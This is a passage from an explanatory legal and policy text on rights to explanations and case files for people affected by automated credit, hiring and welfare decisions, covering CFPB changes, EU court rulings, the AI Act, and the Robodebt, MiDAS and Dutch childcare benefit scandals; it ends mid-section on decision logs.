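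Sergio Ramirez ran into a similar mix-up in 2011, when a California car dealer refused to sell to him because his TransUnion credit report carried an alert linking him to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only names. When he asked for his file, TransUnion sent a copy without the alert, which arrived separately the next day. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. In 2021 the Supreme Court allowed only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to a business to claim for the inaccurate alerts. The others also had false alerts in their files, but the Court found no concrete harm because no one outside the company had received them.

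### What the CFPB withdrew

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists among them a 2022 circular on refusal reasons, in which the agency had said that lenders may not use a model so opaque that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) also lists a circular that warned lenders against ticking the nearest box on the agency's sample refusal form when it did not match the real reason, and another on how thoroughly credit bureaus must investigate disputes.

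The notice rule and its official interpretation still stand, so a lender with an opaque model still has to give accurate reasons. However, an applicant can no longer point to a current federal document that spells this out for algorithms. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out that the withdrawal notice did not question the content of any document. The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

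Enforcement has weakened more than the text of the law. *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Goodwin, reports that the CFPB dismissed six credit-reporting matters in 2025 and largely suspended new enforcement in that area. According to Mondaq's *Credit Reporting*, the agency did keep its lawsuit accusing the credit bureau Experian of failing to deal properly with consumers' disputes.

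The agency has also made it harder to complain. Since February 2026, people with a credit-report problem must first dispute it with the bureau and wait up to 45 days. They must also attest that they have done so, according to Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*. The agency has a reason to want fewer complaints, since it received 6.6 million in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure, and blames credit-repair firms and social media influencers (Berry 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). Advocates quoted in NCLC's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* say the changes create obstacles for people who need help. Asking people to try the bureau first is defensible because the bureau can delete an entry and the CFPB cannot, but less so when the complaint is that the bureau never investigates properly.

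### The European right, and the SCHUFA judgment

The GDPR covers any organisation that processes personal data, so it applies well beyond credit. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract and decisions the person has explicitly consented to. In those two cases, they can insist that a human steps in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

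Article 15 of the GDPR lets a refused applicant get a copy of her data, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Where Article 22 on automated decisions applies, she can also get "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organisation must normally answer within a month, free of charge. If it refuses her request, she can complain to the national data protection authority or go to court.

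Credit bureaus used to be able to avoid explaining automated decisions by arguing that lenders made them. The German bureau SCHUFA made this argument after a lender refused a woman credit. It gave her her score and a rough outline of its method, but kept the weights secret. The lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The bureau must then explain the score, as only it can.

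An applicant cannot see how strongly a lender drew on a score, because that happens inside the lender's own procedures. New York's hiring law has the same weakness. If the lender also considers several other things, the applicant may have no right to learn the bureau's logic, though she can still get her data.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The fullest account of what the GDPR requires comes from a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a woman, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the company to explain the assessment, and the company claimed trade secrecy. In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had infringed Article 15. It had given CK a score and a statement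 that certain socio-demographic data had counted equally, which did not let her understand the result.

That ruling became final, but the company supplied nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, declared that the company had done enough. CK went back to court. The information she had been given showed that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment the phone operator received had led to the opposite result.

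The judge in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the data behind each factor, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The judge then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the law requires.

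In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". This settled a long academic argument in which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi had maintained that the GDPR contains no such right. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data in a form that person can understand, even if its model is complex. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

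The Court added that the Vienna judge could find a counterfactual sufficient, meaning a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result. It treated checking the accuracy of her data as a separate matter under the ordinary right to a copy, which also covers the credit profile the company generated about her. If the profile that reached the operator differed from the one she got, the company has to explain the difference.

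Austrian law had generally excluded access wherever it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance, but that the applicant is not automatically entitled to everything either. The company must give the allegedly secret material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests in the particular case. The authority or court may then order full or partial disclosure, but no more than the applicant needs to use her rights effectively. In Marta's case, a judge might reasonably release her own points, the pass mark and the value of a clean record, and withhold the rest of the table.

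This is a sensible compromise, but an explanation that applicants can understand usually has too little detail for them to check, and CK had already received information that did not match what happened to her. Under the Court's scheme, an authority or judge who can see the secret material does most of the checking, so it depends on their having the time and skill.

CK's case also shows how slowly these disputes can move. More than five years passed between the 2019 ruling and the Court's answer, and the case then went back to Vienna for a decision. Because the whole dispute was about information, winning it would not in itself get her the phone contract.

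### The Consumer Credit Directive and Article 86

A newer EU law, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, gives refused borrowers a more direct way to get an explanation and contest the decision. National rules under the directive had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the borrower can obtain human intervention from the lender, including a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses her credit must tell her about the automated processing and how to contest the result.

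The directive is better for Marta than the GDPR in two ways. It applies even if the machine did not decide alone, so she need not show how strongly anyone relied on the score. It also gives her a review that could directly reverse the refusal, although the lender may refuse again. The directive does not cover mortgages, and it probably would not cover CK either, because paying monthly for a phone service as one uses it is not credit.

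Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, public benefits and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it, so it will probably be used mainly outside credit, for example where a recruiter makes the final choice with the help of a ranking.

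Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU passed an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III. The law did not amend Article 86, so its date did not change.

Taken at face value, this gives people a right to an explanation without most of what would make it useful. The postponed sections contain the logging duties, which would create a record to base an explanation on, and the deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system on them. Until those sections apply, a job applicant can demand an explanation under the AI Act, but the Act doesn't require the recruiter to tell them that such a system was used.

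It is not even certain that the right has any present effect. Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1, which does not apply yet. The answer to this objection is fairly good: Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which anyone can read today. A harder objection comes from Article 111. Under its amended text, the Act covers operators of high-risk systems already in service before the Chapter III date only if those systems undergo significant design changes from that date on. Read literally, this exempts every such system now in use. (Systems for public authorities have until August 2030.)

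The literal reading looks stronger, because Article 111 refers to the whole regulation and makes an exception only for the Act's prohibited practices. Its result is odd, though, since the right would keep its original start date but have nothing to apply to for sixteen months. The Court of Justice has not ruled on the question. A lawyer acting for a refused borrower in 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

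### Are explanations worth having?

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that this kind of right is "probably not the remedy you are looking for". They doubted that the explanations engineers can produce for machine-learning models would match what the law asks for, though they thought explanations of one person's case were more promising than explanations of a whole model. They also warned that relying on individual rights risks a "transparency fallacy", because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use them, and many algorithmic harms fall on groups. They preferred duties that organisations must meet without being asked, such as assessing impacts and designing systems with data protection in mind.

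Margot Kaminski, in *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019), reads the GDPR more hopefully. She treats the explanation as a means to the right to contest a decision, so on her reading a company has to disclose enough for the person to mount a challenge. The Court of Justice used similar reasoning in CK's case, saying that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view and contest the decision. Wachter and her co-authors list three aims for counterfactuals: helping people understand a decision, contest it, and know what to change next time.

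Part of this disagreement is factual. If people who receive reasons often find errors and get them corrected, Edwards and Veale are too pessimistic. The best evidence concerns credit files. In a study the Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012, researchers helped 1,001 people review their credit reports. About one in four found an error that might affect their score. Of those who filed disputes, four in five got some change to their report. Slightly more than one in ten of all participants saw their score change, and about one in twenty saw it change by more than 25 points.

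So disputing a credit file often works for people who do it. But the study's participants had expert help and were not drawn from people whom a lender had refused, and the study counted corrected reports, not loans. There seems to be no published figure for how many refused applicants ask for reasons, find a mistake, and end up with the credit they wanted. Complaint totals cannot fill this gap because they do not show who got a correction. Edwards and Veale's worry about time and expertise therefore remains plausible but largely untested in credit.

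Another argument for requiring reasons does not depend on applicants using them. A lender that must state accurate reasons for every refusal has to build or buy a model that can produce them. This limits which models it can deploy, which benefits even applicants who throw the refusal letter away. The requirement has this effect only if somebody checks that the reasons are accurate, which is why the fall in federal enforcement matters.

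### Why one person's reasons rarely reveal discrimination

A refused applicant who suspects discrimination will find little evidence of it in the refusal letter. Suppose a bank gets 500 applications from each of two groups. It refuses 100 people in the first group, 50 of them for a short credit history, and 200 in the second, 150 of them for the same reason. The approval rates are 80 percent and 60 percent, but all 200 people refused for a short history receive the same accurate explanation. To see the pattern, someone would have to compare the letters and know which group each person belongs to. Outside mortgages and some other exceptions, Regulation B bars American lenders from asking applicants their race, so even the bank may not know which racial group an applicant belongs to.

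Wachter and her co-authors acknowledge that counterfactual explanations do not supply the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for bias. If the model does not use race as an input, changing an applicant's race in the data does not change the decision, even when address and credit history largely stand in for race.

The exception is a system that scores the protected characteristic itself. In 2018 a tribunal prohibited a Finnish lender's practice of giving men fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The breakdown of one man's score was enough to show the discrimination.

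Comparing two people is an unreliable way to detect credit discrimination. In 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained publicly that the Apple Card, a credit card from Goldman Sachs, had given him twenty times his wife's limit although they filed joint tax returns. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the bank's customer service and transparency. The regulator could reach a conclusion because it had group data that the couple lacked.

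In the United States, group data has lost much of its legal force in credit. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test", its name for disparate impact, from Regulation B and stated that ECOA does not recognise such claims, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. The regulation still covers refusal notices, and a lender must still give an applicant reasons for refusing her. But under the amended regulation, proof that the lender's scoring disadvantages her group without justification no longer establishes a violation.

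The change took effect on 21 July. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, and three co-plaintiffs sued in May without asking the court to suspend the rule, and that written arguments run until 12 January 2027. The blog predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and that the conservative majority may well agree with the agency. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second lawsuit on 29 October. Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act for now, because the Supreme Court recognised such claims in 2015.

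## The rule and the case file in automated welfare

Unlike a borrower, who can apply to another bank, someone who lives on a state benefit has only one agency to deal with, and that agency can stop her payments or reclaim money it paid years ago. But the agency has to follow rules that a legislature wrote, so she can ask what the rule is, apply it to her own facts, and check whether she reaches the same result.

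For that she needs the *decision rule*, the instruction that turns facts about a person into a result. It might be an income limit, a formula for hours of care, or the points table at Marta's bank. She also needs the *case file*, the data, rule and correspondence on which a decision about one person is based. Agencies often hand over an incomplete file, with the data and correspondence but not the rule.

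An explanation is somebody's account of the decision and can be wrong, while the case file is the underlying material. A log, the record a system makes automatically as it runs, could show that a program used an income of $1,000 for one fortnight in May, but it would not contain the $400 payslip because nobody gave it to the program.

Redoing the calculation can expose a false input or a programming mistake. It can also show that the rule departs from the statute, if she or her lawyer knows the statute. In the cases below, the arithmetic was usually easy once somebody had the rule and the facts, but getting them and making an agency act on the answer took years.

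### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system, which the press called Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid. A person's benefit for a fortnight depends on what she earned in that fortnight, but the tax office held only the yearly totals that employers reported. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps. The system divided the yearly total evenly among the fortnights and compared the average with the income the person had reported at the time. If the average was higher, the department asked her to show that she had not under-reported her income. If she did not, it demanded repayment.

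A casual warehouse worker, for example, stays on one employer's books all year and earns A$26,000. For 16 fortnights he earns A$1,500 each and claims nothing. For the other ten he claims benefit and correctly reports his earnings, which are nothing in five of them and A$400 in each of the other five. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, his income is A$1,000 a fortnight, at which the benefit would be only A$50.

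| Fortnights on benefit | Real earnings | Benefit correctly paid | Benefit at the averaged income | "Overpayment" per fortnight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A$0 | A$500 | A$50 | A$450 | A$2,250 |
| 5 | A$400 | A$350 | A$50 | A$300 | A$1,500 |
| All 10 | | | | | A$3,750 |

He owes nothing, but the department demands A$3,750. It often added a 10 percent penalty when people did not respond, which would raise his bill to A$4,125. With the rule and his payslips, he could prove the mistake on one sheet of paper. *Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018) compared the method to calculating one fortnight's rainfall by dividing the annual figure by 26.

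The scheme also shifted the burden of proof onto the individual. Previously, a mismatch with tax data only started an inquiry. If the person could not produce payslips, officials got them from the employer or the bank, and just 7 percent of mismatches ended in a debt. Under Robodebt, people had to find payslips from as far back as 2010, sometimes from employers that no longer existed. Carney, a law professor, argued that the statute had never allowed this, because a debt exists only if the agency establishes that it overpaid. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020), the scheme let the department raise about 20,000 debts a week, up from 20,000 a year.

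The department's letters did not explain why or how a debt had arisen, and for some periods they had no phone number, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Deanna Amato did not receive her letters because the department sent eight of them to an old address, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). She found out about her debt of around A$3,000 when the department took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. She had worked full time until February 2012 and then become a student, so averaging overstated her income almost fourfold for the six fortnights in question.

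The department got the payslips from her former employer only after she sued. The true overpayment was A$1.48. A freedom of information request later revealed that, by the department's own calculations, it had underpaid her by just over A$480. The government conceded in November 2019 that a debt based only on averaging was unlawful, and she got her refund back with A$92 in interest.

An earlier claimant, Madeleine Masterton, had come close to the same ruling. Within a week of her suit, the department cut her debt from A$3,725.04 to A$602.87. It then recalculated without averaging, found she owed nothing, and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. Correcting one person's file can therefore keep a bad rule in place, because the person with the strongest case gets a remedy before a judge can make a ruling that helps everyone else.

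The tribunal that heard benefit appeals had the same difficulty. Carney, who then sat on it, ruled against averaging in March 2017. According to a minister's speech in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the tribunal later rejected the practice in at least 424 cases. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that 114 decisions accepted it without considering the relevant law. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, and the department did not appeal its losses to the higher level, where decisions were published. People who won had their debts cancelled, while others kept paying.

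#### The legal advice

Nobody outside government could have learned from a case file that officials had been warned. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that reached the cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

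In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, began asking whether the scheme was lawful. Officials handed over the 2014 advice together with newer, more favourable advice. But the later royal commission found that they deliberately held back the instructions given to the 2014 lawyers and falsely claimed that the plan had changed since. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had intentionally misled colleagues in 2015. It did not refer either for prosecution because their key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court.

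The Ombudsman had the most important document but still reached the wrong conclusion, because the file lacked the page needed to understand it. In 2017 Justin Warren, a member of the public, requested Robodebt documents under freedom of information law. The Canberra Times' *Services Australia robodebt documents may finally be released* reports that he was still fighting the refusal in court seven years later. By contrast, the royal commission, which the government set up in August 2022 with power to compel evidence, published thousands of documents within a year.

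#### Two settlements

The value of those documents is unusually easy to estimate because the government settled the same class action twice. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved the first settlement, of about A$112 million. At the time, the judge thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy.

After the royal commission, two members of the class sought to reopen the case and add a claim of misfeasance in public office. That claim requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were, and that they knew of or disregarded the likely harm. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) approved the resulting settlement, which the parties had reached in 2025. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, including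 A$475 million in compensation, which is over four times the first settlement. Some of the increase probably reflects a change of government, since the new ministers had no reason to defend the scheme, but the new claim would have been hopeless without the documents.

According to the judgment, the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and about 381,000 of them paid a total of A$751 million. The government has refunded or cancelled these debts. People who repaid can also choose a fixed A$1,750 in compensation for the harm, without having to give evidence. Those who never paid can get A$1,000 if they prove a loss, and anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment. People whose debts were calculated from payslips they sent in get nothing.

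About 125,000 people will receive compensation, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The number is limited partly because people had to register. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, the fixed payments are expected to end in March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

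### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made much the same error. From October 2013 to August 2015 it let a US$52 million computer system called MiDAS issue findings of fraud. When a claim did not match an employer's records, the system put a questionnaire in the claimant's online account. Many people had long since found work and never checked their accounts. The agency treated a failure to reply as fraud, demanded the benefits back and added a penalty of up to four times the amount.

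The agency accused people of lying but did not tell them how it had reached that conclusion. Lawyers who sued in federal court in 2015 described one of the rules as "income spreading", which divided a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks in that quarter. A claimant who lost her job halfway through the quarter would therefore appear to have worked while drawing benefits.

The agency's own review of the files, made under pressure from that lawsuit, the state auditor and a congressman, produced the decisive evidence. The accusation was wrong in 93 percent of the first 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone. A longer review, which ended in 2017, also covered cases in which staff had taken some part, and 44 percent of those were wrong. Human involvement evidently helped, but not nearly enough. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless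 claimants* (2024), the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions. It refunded about US$21 million.

Compensation took longer. Grant Bauserman sued in September 2015, arguing that the state had taken people's money without due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Michigan law required notice of such a claim within six months. As a result, according to State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022), a 2019 ruling limited the case to people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. Another plaintiff, Karl Williams, had also been falsely accused without explanation, but he was excluded because the state had started taking his wages in February 2015.

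In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court confirmed that the remaining claimants could seek damages. The Court of Claims gave final approval to a US$20 million settlement more than eight years after Bauserman sued (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people shared it and will get back more than the agency took (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). The agency had at first estimated that the automated findings affected upwards of 40,000 people (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024), and most of them got a refund at best.

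### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority gives parents an allowance for childcare, and parents must pay a share of the cost themselves. During the 2010s the authority stopped the allowance for tens of thousands of parents and demanded back years of payments, often treating small gaps in the paperwork as fraud. When parents sent the documents it had asked for, it frequently told them only that the documents were insufficient.

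Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the allowance is €9,000, and the mother can prove that she paid €800 of her €1,000 share. A proportionate rule would treat €9,800 of the costs as proved and reclaim 2 percent of the allowance, or €180. In such cases the authority reclaimed the whole €9,000. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake, which lay in the authority's reading of the law. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, had accepted that reading for years.

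The authority also held back much of the file, and did not always give courts all the documents on a parent's case. In late 2019, some parents who asked for their files received them with page after page blacked out. In March 2017, one of its own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, had advised that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her memo did not become public until late 2020.

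Several people outside the authority exposed this. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, found a pattern among parents she represented from one childminding agency. The national ombudsman upheld their complaints in 2017, and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament kept asking for documents. In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021.

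Each recognised victim gets at least €30,000 and relief from debts. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents, so the flat payments alone come to about €1.2 billion. Parents who lost the allowance in 2014 waited around seven years for the flat payment, and many were still waiting in 2025 for a decision on their larger losses.

### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

In the United States, the strongest right to see the rule and the case file often comes from the Constitution. A state may not take a person's property without due process, and in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court applied this to welfare benefits. The recipient must get notice of the reasons and a hearing before the payments end. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges decide how much procedure is enough by weighing what the person stands to lose, how likely the current procedure is to produce a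 mistake and how much a further safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government.

Arkansas pays for helpers who wash, dress and feed disabled people at home. Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours each person needed. The state then began using an algorithm to set the hours from answers to an assessment questionnaire. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the claimants' lawyer, reports that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme lost hours, with cuts of 20 to 50 percent for people with conditions such as cerebral palsy and quadriplegia. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Legal Aid files lawsuit against DHS* (2016) reports that Bradley Ledgerwood lost 43 percent of his hours and a Ms Jacobs 22 percent, "without any explanation", although neither client's health had improved.

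Recipients knew their new hours but not which answers had affected the result. Legal Aid got the formula and the means to test it through its lawsuits, and redoing the calculation exposed errors. Colin Lecher reported in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018) that the software supplier had used a version that ignored problems related to diabetes. The program also miscoded cerebral palsy, which Ledgerwood has, and this error gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few.

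According to the Associated Press (2018), the judge who stopped the algorithm in May 2018 relied instead on the state's failure to give adequate public notice before adopting the formula. He banned it until the state issued a proper rule. This remedy came two years after the cuts. Compensation was modest and slow. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023) reports US$460,000 for three people, including their lawyers' fees, and improvements to the programme for roughly 11,000 people.

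Idaho's case has gone on longer. The state sets a yearly budget for the care of each adult with developmental disabilities, and software calculated that budget from an assessor's inputs, according to *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*. When budgets fell, the state's notices did not explain why. The judge wrote that one version offered "nothing more than the general explanation that several factors may have affected" the budget, as quoted in ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance*. The state called the formula a trade secret.

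The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in January 2012 and got the formula by court order. Its experts found that the state had built the formula on badly flawed data and had thrown out much of that data. In 2016 the court held that the state was depriving people of property arbitrarily, and an injunction restored more than US$16 million in assistance. A settlement gave each person the right to copy her whole assessment, including the scoring book the assessor fills out, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. She can use the scoring book to check the inputs herself.

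Idaho then considered a new assessment tool whose publisher did not let benefit recipients see the manual, and the state asked the court to approve this. The court refused. ACLU of Idaho's *Judge rules against Idaho Medicaid program* (2023) quotes its ruling that keeping the manual from people during their appeals "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process". The state could release the manual or choose another tool. The ruling follows easily from the *Mathews* test, since the person could lose essential care, could hardly find a mistake without the manual, and was asking for a document that already existed. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert, to help design a replacement system, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The replacement was still unfinished twelve years after the suit began, although the claimants had won nearly every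 ruling.

Due process binds governments, so it would not help Marta against her letting agent. Someone also has to enforce it in each state. In 2026, legal aid groups sued over a similar home-care algorithm in Nebraska, according to the National Health Law Program's *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services*.

### Who found the rule

In every case the people affected had some of the facts, but somebody else had to get the rest.

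| Case | What claimants could learn alone | What others obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Their real earnings, if they had kept payslips | Payslips from employers, through the test cases; legal advice, through the royal commission |
| MiDAS | That the state had accused them or taken their money | The error rates, through a lawsuit, auditors and a congressman |
| Dutch childcare benefits | That the allowance had stopped | Internal memos and missing documents, through a lawyer, the ombudsman, reporters and parliament |
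| Arkansas and Idaho | Their new hours or budget | The formulas and the errors in them, through court cases |

This is consistent with the idea that a person with the rule and her inputs can show the error, but it suggests that a lawyer will usually do the arithmetic. A harder problem is that proof of the error had no effect on the department until a court that could bind it was about to rule. Australians could read about averaging in the press from early 2017, and lawyers published the argument against it soon after, yet the scheme ran for almost three more years.

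To address both problems, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent experts to examine, and give people a clear way to seek review. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-level decisions on social security. Publishing such decisions would have helped at least as much as the measures for departments, since hundreds of thousands of people could have learned from one ruling that they did not have to pay.

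Agencies often object that people will cheat if they know the rule, but this objection is weak for a formula that sets benefits. Legislatures already publish income limits, and a claimant who wants more hours of care still has to convince an assessor that she cannot dress herself. The objection is stronger when the rule decides whom to investigate.

### When there is no formula to redo

Some agencies use a machine-learning model only to choose whose claim to check. The Dutch tax authority used one from 2013. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model learned from past applications which ones were likely to contain mistakes, and how officials checked the applications with the highest scores without seeing the reasons for those scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

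If a mother obtains this model, her data and her score of 0.8, she can run the program again and will get 0.8. No payslip or receipt can show that the right score was 0.3, because the score is a prediction about people who resemble her. Even a perfectly correct claim would not make the prediction wrong. She could still find a false input, such as a wrong nationality, but otherwise she cannot tell from the rule and the file whether the selection was fair.

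Group figures might reveal unequal treatment. Suppose a welfare agency has 10,000 claimants, 2,000 of them foreign citizens, and has overpaid 5 percent of both foreigners and nationals. It uses a model to select 300 foreigners and 200 nationals for investigation. Foreigners are then six times as likely to be investigated (15 percent against 2.5 percent), though they are no more likely to have been overpaid. If the model is no better than chance within each group, investigators will find 15 overpaid foreigners and 10 overpaid nationals. If the agency then trains its next model on these results and counts everyone it did not investigate as correctly paid, foreigners will again look six times as risky.

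Reporters were able to test such a model in Rotterdam, which had used it from 2017 to 2021 to choose welfare recipients for investigation. The city gave the model itself to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. For *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), Lighthouse and *Wired* changed one characteristic at a time and recorded how the score changed. Being a woman, a parent or a weak speaker of Dutch tended to raise the score. Disclosing a learned rule can therefore still produce evidence, but in this case the testing took specialists, the evidence was about groups, and the city had already stopped using the model.

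A court can also act without seeing the model. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined personal data to pick out possible fraudsters. The government had refused to reveal the risk model, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour if they knew how it worked. The court ruled that nobody could check for discrimination without the model, and that this lack of transparency violated the right to private life. The campaigners won an order to stop the system, but nobody received compensation.

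Once a score has singled someone out, what the agency must prove next matters more to her than why she was selected. Australia's old data match only selected people to check, and it did fairly little damage while officials had to establish people's real earnings before claiming a debt. Robodebt kept the match and dropped that step. The Dutch authority likewise left parents to prove with receipts that they had done nothing wrong. If investigators have to ignore the score and make their case from documents, an innocent person can answer them with an ordinary case file, even if nobody can tell her why the model flagged her.

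## Logs of individual decisions

Someone turned down for a job or a loan by software needs the system's log, its automatic record of inputs, outputs and actions. Her papers do not show which data the program read, what it calculated, or whether anybody looked at the result before the refusal went out. An ordinary case file is more useful against an agency that has to prove a debt from documents, and is often enough in those cases.

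Logging differs from monitoring, which means watching a system as it runs to catch problems. Staff often monitor by reading logs, but a dashboard that shows warnings without storing them leaves no evidence. An audit examines a system at one point in time and usually reports on groups, as New York's bias audits do. An explanation gives reasons, which a log need not contain. For example, a log might show that a program gave an application 61 points at 02:14, but not why.

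### What a log needs to contain

Suppose that Marta applies in March 2028 for a job as a payroll clerk. The employer's software reads her CV, scores it out of 100 and marks everyone below 65 for rejection. She has nine years' experience, but the program misreads the dates. A useful log would contain these entries:

| Field | Marta's entry | What it helps her establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2028, 02:14 | The order of events, and when deadlines start |
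| System version | 4.2 | Which program to test |
| Inputs | Payroll experience: 2 years | That the data was false |
| Output | 61 | The result she is contesting |
| Threshold | 65 | That her score meant rejection |
| Who could override, and whether they did | Recruiter 17, who opened the entry at 09:30 and changed nothing | Whether a human decided |
| What the employer did with the output | Rejection email at 09:31 | That the score led to the refusal |

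The version and the inputs matter most for compensation. With both, an expert can enter nine years instead of two and run the same program again. If the new score is 72, the mistake kept her off the shortlist, but if it is 63, she would have failed anyway. Marta could not establish whether a mistake had changed the outcome for the flat. The test is much weaker if the provider has since replaced version 4.2 and kept no copy. Some systems, including many built on large language models, can give the same CV different scores on different runs, so the expert would have to run the corrected CV many times and report how often it passes.

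The override entry matters because an applicant's right to an explanation can depend on how heavily the deployer relied on a score, as in the SCHUFA case, and she cannot see that from outside. If the logs show that recruiters opened 4,000 low-scoring applications and overruled the software six times, a court could reasonably conclude that the software made the decisions, though recruiters would also rarely overrule a very accurate program.

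### Which questions a log can answer

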